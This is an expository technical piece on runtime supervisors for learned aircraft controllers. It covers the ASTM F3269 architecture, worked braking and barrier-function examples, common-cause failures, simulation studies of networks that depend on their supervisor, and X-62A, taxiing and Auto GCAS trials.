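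Such a system's safety depends on having one simple, reliable core, rather than just two different programs, according to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper. Foo notes that dividing the development effort among several programs can make a system more or less reliable. Sha lists three things to verify about the core: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must always run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen.

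### What ASTM F3269 requires of each part

The standards body ASTM International turned this idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft of the second edition, which ASTM published in 2021. In the standard, "complex function" means the learned controller or any other software that its makers cannot certify in the usual way.

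| Part | What it does | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft in normal conditions | Nothing |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies | The other parts never act on unchecked data |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both | It detects misbehaviour while recovery is still possible |
| Switch | Passes one set of commands to the aircraft | It follows the monitor's choice |
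| Recovery function | Takes over when the monitor triggers | It keeps the aircraft safe wherever the complex function may operate |

Every part except the complex function must meet the design assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If a network does a level A job, its monitor, switch and recovery function must all be level A. Developers must still do the strictest assurance work, but on software that is simple enough for it.

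Under the standard, designers also list the conditions in which they want the complex function to operate, such as a range of speeds. For all of these conditions, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build one or forbid flight in those conditions. If a drone's recovery function can cope with winds of up to 12 metres a second, the network may not fly in stronger winds, however well it handles them.

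A monitor can work without examining the complex function. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project studied a cargo drone whose monitor enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross. If the drone crosses it, the supervisor ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. The monitor needs the aircraft's position and the map, and it works the same way whether the fault is in a network, a sensor or a motor.

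Another example from the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Its first backup is a recovery function, and its second is the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. A drone that has lost its command link does not have this second backup.

The supervisor's own rules can also be wrong. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues use RTLola, a language in which engineers write the monitor's rules as short equations. A compiler turns these into code and calculates before the flight how much memory the monitor will need. One example checks that the error in another aircraft's bearing does not exceed 0.8 degrees beyond a certain range. The printed listing has the comparison backwards, so the monitor would raise the alarm only when the error was acceptable. The listing is an illustration, not flight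 software, and a reader can find the mistake in a single line.

### How early the supervisor must act

An aircraft can be beyond recovery even though it has broken no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but will. The supervisor therefore has to act at the last point from which recovery is possible, which depends on speed, braking and delay.

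Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s towards a building. It can brake at 4 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the monitor's trigger and the start of braking. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *b*,

override distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 8 = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The drone covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 50 metres while braking. If the supervisor takes control slightly more than 60 metres from the building, the drone stops just short of it.

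If the measured distance can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the building may be only 55 metres away when the instruments show 60, and the drone would hit it at about 6 m/s. To be safe, the supervisor has to take over at a measured distance of 65 metres.

The braking rate matters even more. If a tailwind or a weak battery reduces it to 3 m/s², the drone needs 77 metres to stop. If the supervisor acts at 60 metres, the drone will hit the building at 10 m/s. The supervisor's guarantee therefore depends on how accurately it models the aircraft.

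Margins wide enough to cover all of these errors would cause needless interventions. Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s and the learned controller always turns it aside in good time, so that its closest distance to the building is 62 metres. With exact measurements and a limit of 60 metres, the supervisor never intervenes. With the 65-metre limit, it intervenes whenever the measured distance is 65 metres or less. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 metres too short to 5 metres too long, and stays the same during a pass, the supervisor intervenes on four passes out of five, though the drone is never in danger.

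Margins also make the drone slower. With 30 metres clear ahead, the same formula allows a speed of 13.6 m/s. Keeping 5 metres in reserve reduces this to 12.3 m/s. In a street full of obstacles, a supervisor with large margins might hardly let the drone move.

A formula is enough for braking towards a wall. In more complicated surroundings, the supervisor can simulate the recovery manoeuvre several times a second and take over when the simulated path is about to become unsafe. The path must end in a state the aircraft can safely maintain, such as hovering for a multirotor drone or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation handles changing surroundings better, but gets less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Instead of simulating one path, the supervisor can compute all the states the aircraft might reach given wind and other disturbances. *Assuring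 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this method as a basis for switching.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) states that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. They also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the supervisor does so as soon as the aircraft is safe again, a faulty controller may steer straight back to the limit, and control will pass back and forth. Some designs therefore keep the recovery function in control until it has finished its manoeuvre or a person has reset the system.

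### Correcting a command instead of switching

A safety filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires, rather than handing over to another controller. It leaves commands that are already safe unchanged.

Most filters of this kind use a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the aircraft. This function gives a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the braking example, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is the distance to the building minus the distance needed to stop:

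*h* = *d* − *v*² / 8

The filter allows a command *u* only if

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The margin may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero once the margin reaches zero. An aircraft that starts inside the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves that set.

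If the controller commands *u*<sub>des</sub>, the filter selects the permitted *u* that minimizes (*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)². For many aircraft models, the condition that determines which *u* are permitted is linear in *u*, so a computer can solve this minimization fast enough for use in flight.

To see what the filter does to the drone, let α(*h*) = 0.5 × *h* and let *u* be the drone's acceleration towards the building. The distance then changes at the rate −*v* and the speed at the rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/4. Putting this into the condition gives

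*u* ≤ −4 + 2*h* / *v*

| Distance to the building at 20 m/s | Margin *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 50 m | Speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | Holding speed, but not speeding up |
| 70 m | 20 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 0 m | Braking at 4 m/s² |

A switching supervisor would leave the drone alone until 50 metres and then apply full braking. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Increasing the 0.5 makes it intervene later and more sharply. When Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on a similar problem, the filter kept slightly further from the limit because it intervened earlier and more gently.

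The condition is useful only if there is always a possible command that satisfies it. In this example there is, because full braking at 4 m/s² is enough whenever *h* is zero or more. Finding a function with this property is the hard part for a real aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution or a gust pushes the aircraft out of the safe set.

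*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out the evidence a military certifier would need before accepting a filter around a neural network, none of which requires understanding the network's weights. The developers have to justify their model of the aircraft, the limits they assume for wind and other disturbances, the delays in the system and how accurately the aircraft follows commands. They also have to show that they derived the barrier functions correctly.

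### Multiplying the error rates

The numerical case for supervision is that two moderately reliable parts can make a very reliable whole. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and the supervisor misses one such error in 100,000. Then the rate of uncaught errors is

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 per billion flight hours

This equals the target for catastrophic failures of large aircraft. The controller's share of it, one in 10,000, is practical to test, since about 30,000 hours without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence.

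The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that whatever causes an error in the controller makes the supervisor no more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that 1% of the controller's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. For example, a satellite receiver might report a position that is 30 metres wrong. The network steers towards a building, and the monitor, which uses the same receiver, calculates that the building is at a safe distance. The rate is now

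1/10,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/100,000) ≈ 1 per million flight hours

This is a thousand times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared 1%. If engineers made the supervisor ten times better at catching the other errors, the total would improve by less than a tenth of a percent. To keep the total near one per billion, they would have to ensure that shared causes account for well under one error in 100,000.

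A cause outside the electronics can make both the controller and the supervisor fail. In the cargo aircraft accident, a supervisor that took its obstacle heights from the faulty mission plan would have approved the descent. A violent gust may also cause the controller to make errors and make the recovery manoeuvre less effective.

*GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering, cites evidence of this problem from operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. The main common-cause concern there is software faults that every identical copy contains, and the established defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends the same defence for learned components, by pairing different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Torens and colleagues report that aviation software rules let manufacturers develop redundant parts less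 rigorously only if the parts are dissimilar and the manufacturer has dealt with common-cause failures.

Independence is much harder to demonstrate than to assume. To show by trial that a supervisor misses fewer than one error in 100,000, engineers must see it catch about 300,000 in a row. If the errors came only from normal flying, at one per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours. Testing the whole system directly would take just as long, so multiplying the two failure rates does not by itself save any testing. Engineers save testing by producing errors on purpose. They can feed the supervisor hundreds of thousands of bad commands in a simulator, and can also prove that its rules catch them. But a simulator contains only the shared causes of failure that somebody thought to include, and a proof holds only if the sensors work as specified. The figure of one failure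 per billion hours is therefore believable only where engineers can point to physical reasons for independence, such as separate sensors, processors and power supplies.

### Sensing that the monitor can trust

The most serious objection to supervising a learned controller is that even a monitor with perfect rules is useless if it cannot detect the hazard. In the encounter over farmland, the drone may depend on learned camera software to find a light aircraft that broadcasts no position. If the monitor relies on the same software to list nearby traffic, it will approve any manoeuvre that avoids the aircraft on that list. When the software overlooks an aircraft, the monitor will miss the error every time rather than once in 100,000 times.

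Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that looks for signals that have stopped, gone stale or left their plausible range. It detects a dead sensor, but not software that fails to recognise an aeroplane in images from a working camera.

A better answer is to give the monitor a second source of information. Torens and colleagues explain how this works for aircraft that do broadcast their position. The broadcasts are precise but not reliable enough to act on alone, and somebody could fake them. Under the standards Torens and colleagues cite, a detect-and-avoid system may manoeuvre automatically only if another sensor on board has confirmed the broadcast. The sensor and the broadcast must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in height, among other conditions, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds. If the check fails, the monitor restricts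 what the avoidance function may do, for instance by withholding warnings or allowing only horizontal manoeuvres.

To detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, the monitor needs a sensor such as radar, which can measure the distance to an object without recognising what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex idea to perception itself, with a learned detector and a safety component that exchange information. But a simple sensor's range may be too short. If it detects the light aircraft at 500 metres, the drone has about seven seconds to avoid it at the closing speed of 140 knots assumed earlier. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the drone could fly there only if its recovery manoeuvre works within that time.

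A deterministic supervisor is a convincing safeguard against hazards that simple instruments can measure, such as the ground, a mapped boundary or an excessive bank angle. It is much weaker against small, silent aircraft, the hazard that drones most need learned software to handle.

### Recovery among other aircraft and other monitors

Hovering and circling are safe only if nothing else is approaching. In dense traffic, a drone that suddenly stops may be in the path of the one behind it, so the supervisor could cause a collision by overriding a doubtful command from the network. A recovery path that was clear when the supervisor checked it may also be blocked a few seconds later.

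Designers can reduce this risk by including other aircraft in the definition of a safe state and verifying several recovery manoeuvres instead of one. The supervisor then discards any manoeuvre that would cause a conflict, and the learned controller may continue as long as at least one remains. When the last one is about to become unavailable, the supervisor has to use it. The coverage rule forbids the drone to fly anywhere that traffic could rule out every manoeuvre. This protects people, but it also excludes some of the crowded airspace where companies would like to use learned controllers.

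Recovery is also harder when several monitors trigger at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. One recovery function pulls up, and the other turns back. With five monitors, two or more can be active in 26 different combinations, and designers need to decide how the aircraft should respond to each.

One solution is to rank the dangers and deal with the most urgent first, as a human pilot would. The aircraft then avoids the ground but may cross the geofence, which could be acceptable over a field but not next to an airport. Another is to build a single recovery function that considers all the limits together. It can find a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, such as a climbing turn, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify, so it loses some of the simplicity that justified the supervisor. The same problem arises in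 mathematical form in safety filters, where Rowanhill and colleagues require proof that a single command can satisfy all the barrier functions at once.

F3269 requires designers to give the monitor a clear order of priority, so that the switch always receives one unambiguous instruction, but it lets them choose the order. Nagarajan and colleagues list the choice between competing monitors and recovery functions among the problems that need more research. Engineers can work through the conflicts between two or three limits by hand. Using a learned controller instead would not remove the conflicts, and nobody could inspect beforehand how it would settle them.

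### Hazards nobody listed, and better manoeuvres

A supervisor enforces only the limits it has been given. Rowanhill and colleagues state that their safety argument applies only to hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same limitation in road vehicles. Most existing filters check for collisions, the edge of the road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the vehicle can complete its journey with the resources it has left. A drone could have a similar problem if its controller kept trying to fly through a geofence, because the filter would hold it safely at the boundary until the battery ran out.

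Designers can add limits as they discover them. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues treat the remaining fuel as part of the state, so running out counts as leaving the safe set. The list of limits can be fairly short because it covers dangerous outcomes, not their causes. A neural network can go wrong in countless ways, but on a drone most of them end in a collision, a loss of control or a flight into forbidden airspace. A monitor that watches for these outcomes will catch errors that nobody predicted. It will still miss any outcome that nobody thought of, as will hand-written control software.

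The remaining objection is that the supervisor may stop the learned controller from doing something better. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a mast, and the drone only needs to move 5 metres sideways to miss it. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², this takes about 1.6 seconds, and the drone travels 32 metres forwards in that time. With 10 metres for the delay, it can start to swerve as late as 42 metres from the mast. A supervisor that can only brake will take over at 60 metres and stop the drone unnecessarily.

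Engineers could add swerving to the list of recovery manoeuvres, but it is harder to verify than braking. A drone that brakes stops in space it has already checked, while one that swerves is still moving at 20 m/s in a new direction, where there may be another mast. To avoid crashing into the ground, the supervisor on the F-16 fighter uses only one manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, though a skilled pilot could sometimes find a better one.

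The aircraft loses more performance the more often the controller's best manoeuvre lies outside what the supervisor can verify. When this is rare, the loss is worth accepting for a limit that engineers can check. But a supervisor that often has to step in will be flying the aircraft much of the time, so the operator gains little from having a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a supervisor when a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the supervisor adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.

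## Simulations and flight trials of learned controllers

How often a supervisor has to step in depends on the learned controller, and developers can measure this only by running the two together. The rate matters for safety as well as performance, because the earlier calculation of one uncaught error per billion flight hours assumed that the controller makes a dangerous error only once in 10,000 hours. A network that has learned to rely on its supervisor could make far more errors, and the supervisor would have to catch almost all of them.

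### Networks that rely on their supervisor

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each one contributes. The team trained 880 networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Some networks balanced a pendulum, and others docked one spacecraft with another while a supervisor enforced speed limits. None of the tasks involved an aircraft. For each set-up, the team trained ten networks from different random starts, then tested each network 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off.

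Networks came to depend on the supervisor in some set-ups but not in others. The clearest case was docking in two dimensions with a supervisor that simulated its recovery manoeuvre before deciding whether to switch. Those networks docked in 92% of tests with the supervisor on and in 34% with it off. When training subtracted a small penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, networks trained with the penalty did about equally well with the supervisor on and off, at 89% and 92%. Even within one set-up, some networks became dependent and others did not, depending on the random start. A developer therefore has to test the network that will fly with its supervisor switched off.

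The docking rate can also hide the problem. The next table covers two-dimensional docking with a supervisor that compares the spacecraft's state with a predefined safe set. The last column is the average number of violations divided by the average number of time steps.

| How the networks trained | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off | Time steps over a speed limit, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|
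| No supervisor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| No supervisor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Supervisor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Supervisor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Supervisor, network learns from the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |

The networks in the third row did not need their supervisor to dock, but they broke a speed limit two-thirds of the time when it was off. When it was on, the supervisor intervened in 242 of the 349 time steps in an average attempt, so it was controlling the spacecraft for most of the approach. With the penalty, which was only 0.001 per step compared with a reward of 1 for docking, the supervisor intervened about once in 710 steps.

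These docking results come from one training algorithm. A second algorithm almost never produced a network that could dock in this task, and Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to the rewards, which had been chosen for the first algorithm.

Networks that trained with a penalty but no supervisor were consistently among the best. A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so developers can train a network this way and add the supervisor afterwards. Two recent drone projects also add a safety filter after training. In *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Naeem and Haque (2026) train a network in a simple simulated environment and then use it with a filter in more complex ones. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) filter the commands of a network that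 uses vision to fly a quadrotor between obstacles. Both teams report good performance, and Zhang and colleagues say their method beats conventional planners.

Such comparisons deserve some caution. Hamilton and colleagues reran earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning with the original code and found that the new methods often had an advantage, such as easier starting positions. Under equal conditions, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

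A newer ablation, in *Learning When to Act* (2026), included a simulated quadrotor. The paper's networks choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the supervisor and its penalty, one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. The study removed both together, so it cannot show which mattered. In another variant, with a fixed waiting time, the supervisor intervened on 80.6% of steps in the pendulum task, and the result was in effect a conventional controller.

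A controller that keeps learning in flight may treat the filter's corrections as disturbances and counteract them. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) adds a mechanism to keep a learned add-on from working against its filter, and reports that the aircraft stayed within its limits.

### Correcting the command or correcting the data

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) compared two ways of protecting drones whose satellite positions are wrong. Each simulated run had about 65 drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, on fixed routes that crossed and merged. Each drone had a network, trained with accurate positions, that chose every second whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

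Zongo and Wei then introduced position errors of up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction and speed errors of up to 2 m/s. They chose the errors that best concealed danger, by making other drones seem further away or on diverging courses. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

Both methods start by working out the most dangerous traffic situation that could exist given the faulty data. The first passes the network's command through a safety filter that checks it against that situation. The second gives the network the worst-case positions and speeds in place of the measured ones, and does not alter its command.

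Filtering the commands made no measurable difference. At its most cautious setting, the filter overrode almost every decision when the data were nearly accurate, but the drones were no safer. As Zongo and Wei gave more weight to closing speed, the drones eventually did worse with the filter than without it. Correcting the data reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over all levels of error.

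Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the filter looks only one second ahead, while the network has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so an override interrupts the sequence. The experiment fits this explanation but does not test it separately. It also does not show that safety filters fail in general, because Zongo and Wei designed this one by hand, added it to a network that had trained without it, and gave it only three commands to choose from.

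The near collisions continued even though the filter could nearly always find a command that met its safety condition. Its prediction was based on the other drone holding its speed, but that drone was also adjusting its speed every second.

When the correction was applied to position data that was already accurate, near collisions rose from two to eight over 100 runs, because the network reacted to dangers that did not exist. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the increase is uncertain. The method also depends on a good estimate of how large the errors can be. When the assumed limit was much too low, near collisions stayed frequent.

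The more serious drawback is that the method relies on an unverified network to respond correctly. A verified command filter's guarantee does not depend on the network, and Zongo and Wei accept that a certifier might prefer the filter for that reason, even though it performed worse in this simulation.

### A neural network that taxis

On the ground, the recovery function can stop the aircraft. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate.

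Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One used satellite navigation, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. The supervisor used the estimate with the smallest uncertainty and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

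The engineers trained the network badly to provoke errors. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases, and Cofer reports that it kept the aircraft safe. The presentation does not specify the number of runs or interventions, or whether the aircraft was real or simulated.

The demonstration therefore supports only the conclusion that this supervisor can catch steering errors caused by unfamiliar light. Light does not affect the satellite and inertial monitors, which is a physical reason to expect them to be independent of the network. The monitor that looks for the painted line is less independent because it also needs usable images. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. On a runway they can,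 because the hazard can be measured as distance from a known line and the aircraft can stop.

### Planning for a learned wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental control software. Aircraft in formation cannot stop, and they may be only a few hundred feet apart.

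The method, systems theoretic process analysis, is a way to find accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. For each command in the system, analysts ask whether it could cause harm if it is given in the wrong situation, not given, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. They then write requirements to prevent each harmful case. The team began with six hazards that could lead to five kinds of loss, including injury, damage to the aircraft and failure of the mission.

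The plan has three layers of protection. A safety filter keeps the wingman away from the lead aircraft and inside a geofence. A separate monitor built into the test aircraft tracks quantities such as speed, bank angle and load, and returns control to the pilot if one of them exceeds its limit. A safety pilot on board monitors the flight and can take over at any time.

One of the fourteen common causes on the team's list is a loss of GPS, which could lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. Losing GPS could disable both functions of the filter, since both need the wingman's position. The built-in monitor might not detect the danger, because the wingman can fly towards the lead at a normal speed and bank angle. The pilot would then have to prevent a collision, and would need to see the lead to do so. Under the plan, the wingman therefore stays level with the lead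 or below it when they are within 500 feet of each other.

The wingman should stay out of the lead's jet wash, and should close at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet away. These and similar rules are "soft" constraints: they guide training, but the supervisor does not strictly enforce them. Passing briefly through the jet wash may do no harm, for example, while staying in it could cause a loss of control.

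Much of the plan's safety comes from restricting the test conditions. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and clear weather, high enough to rule out hitting the ground, and the pilot would take over if other traffic came close. A successful test would provide no evidence about flight at night, in cloud or in traffic, but it would extend the ablation study to a real aircraft, because the plan compares networks trained with and without a supervisor.

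### Dogfights with the X-62A

The best-known trials of learned controllers on a full-size aircraft used the X-62A. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US military's research agency DARPA, dates the first flights to early December 2022. DARPA had started with simulated dogfights less than three years earlier. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. These began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes.

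Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the learned controller independently but never had to during the dogfights. That claim covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop reports how often the aircraft's automatic limits cut in. The Department of Defense had not told DefenseScoop who won the dogfights.

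Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, they would have provided little evidence about rare failures. The chance of an intervention on the next flight could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that the same controller flew every time, but the software changed so often that each version flew very little. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, or nearly 5,000 per flight. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the software daily and flew the new version the next morning.

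An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update the controllers from flight data and fly them again within hours, without running into airworthiness problems. The aircraft's automatic limits made this pace possible.

The safety pilots were least able to prevent an accident in the nose-to-nose passes, when the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two aircraft that far apart on a collision course would have met in 1.1 seconds. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do anything. The pilot would have had to recognise the error, disengage the controller and turn the aircraft in the time that remained. The trials show that learned controllers can fly demanding manoeuvres close to another aircraft without an accident, but they leave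 open whether the safety pilots could have prevented one.

### A safety filter on the same aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew a safety filter on the X-62A in September 2024 and reported it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). They believe it was the first flight of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The filter supervised a human pilot, not a neural network, and the pilot was told to try to break the limits.

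The filter repeatedly simulates its recovery manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the recovery command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command, with λ = exp(−β*h*)

When *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the limit, where *h* is zero, λ is one and the recovery manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β sets how late and how sharply control shifts. If β were 1, the recovery command would have a 14% share when *h* is 2 and a 90% share when *h* is 0.1.

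The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with limits on height, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a geofence while the aircraft flew along it. The filter kept the aircraft within its height and position limits, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes. But the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the model oversimplified how the controls respond. A wider margin or a better model would fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the height limits as control passed between the pilot and the filter.

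Some tests also produced a rapid loss of speed, which the filter did not prevent because speed was not on its list of limits. This problem of unlisted hazards appeared within five flights of a real aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

The evidence for learned controllers is indirect, because a human pilot gave the commands. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a harder test than ordinary flying, and the filter's mathematics does not depend on who gives the commands. But a network can change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick, and the flights did not test such rapid changes. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% per test point. Singletary, the lead author, runs a company that sells this kind of technology.

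### Separating the learned software from the flight controls

By 2026 the US Air Force was testing learned controllers on standard F-16s as well as on the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that a learned controller was flying one of the F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement includes no figures for how often pilots have taken over.

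The F-16s carry an add-on kit that connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The learned controller can therefore send manoeuvre commands, but the existing software still flies the aircraft. The filter trial on the X-62A used a similar division. The experimental software commanded a roll rate and a load factor, and lower layers calculated how to move the rudder, elevators and ailerons. Zongo and Wei also gave their simulated drones only three speed commands so that the network could never control the motors directly.

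This separation lets engineers replace the learned software without verifying the stabilising software again, and lets the stabilising software block commands that would overload or stall the aircraft. But the separation protects only the lowest layers of control. If a network commands a normal turn into the path of another aircraft, the flight controls will carry it out. In a dogfight, choosing the turn is as critical as flying it, and Kohler describes the software that the X-62A team kept changing as flight-critical.

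DARPA plans to use the F-16s to develop teams of uncrewed aircraft that a human pilot commands. Those aircraft will have nobody on board to operate the switch. A person could take over remotely, but only while the command link is working.

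## The service record of automatic systems that take control from the pilot

Trials of learned controllers take place in chosen conditions with a test pilot on board. Some older automatic systems can also take the controls from the pilot, and several have flown for years with ordinary crews. The four systems below follow rules that engineers wrote, so their service record can't be used to estimate how often a neural network would make a dangerous error. The record is relevant to the supervisors that would have to catch such errors, because those supervisors also follow written rules.

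### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of direction or have passed out. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls this the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to prevent these crashes. It applies run-time assurance to a human pilot instead of a learned controller.

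The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the surrounding ground from a stored digital map. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it levelled its wings and pulled up, and compares that path with the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground, the system does nothing. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it flies the manoeuvre itself. It returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times.

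A simplified calculation shows when that moment comes. If the aircraft is diving at speed *v* and angle θ, takes *t* seconds to roll level, and then pulls up in an arc with acceleration *a*,

height lost = *v* × *t* × sin θ + (*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos θ)

An aircraft that dives at 45 degrees and 300 m/s, takes one second to roll and then pulls up at 40 m/s² (illustrative values, not the F-16's) loses 871 metres, 212 during the roll and 659 during the pull-up. In a 60-degree dive it loses 1,385 metres. An automatic system can wait until the aircraft's height equals this loss plus a margin for errors. If a system only warned the pilot, and the pilot took three seconds to react, the warning in the 45-degree dive would have to come 636 metres higher, and it would sound in many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway.

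The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. A system that put it first could pull up early in every steep dive, which would ruin attacks and might make the aircraft hit another one above it. Pilots would probably switch such a system off. If the system does nothing in a doubtful case, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

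In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over the Arizona desert in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive, from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, and the instructor, who was watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover, but the student was still unconscious. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of descent, it would have covered that distance in about three seconds.

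Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research by the company, the US Air Force and NASA before the system entered service. In the final tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the system fails in fewer than 1.8 of every 1,000 cases, at 95% confidence.

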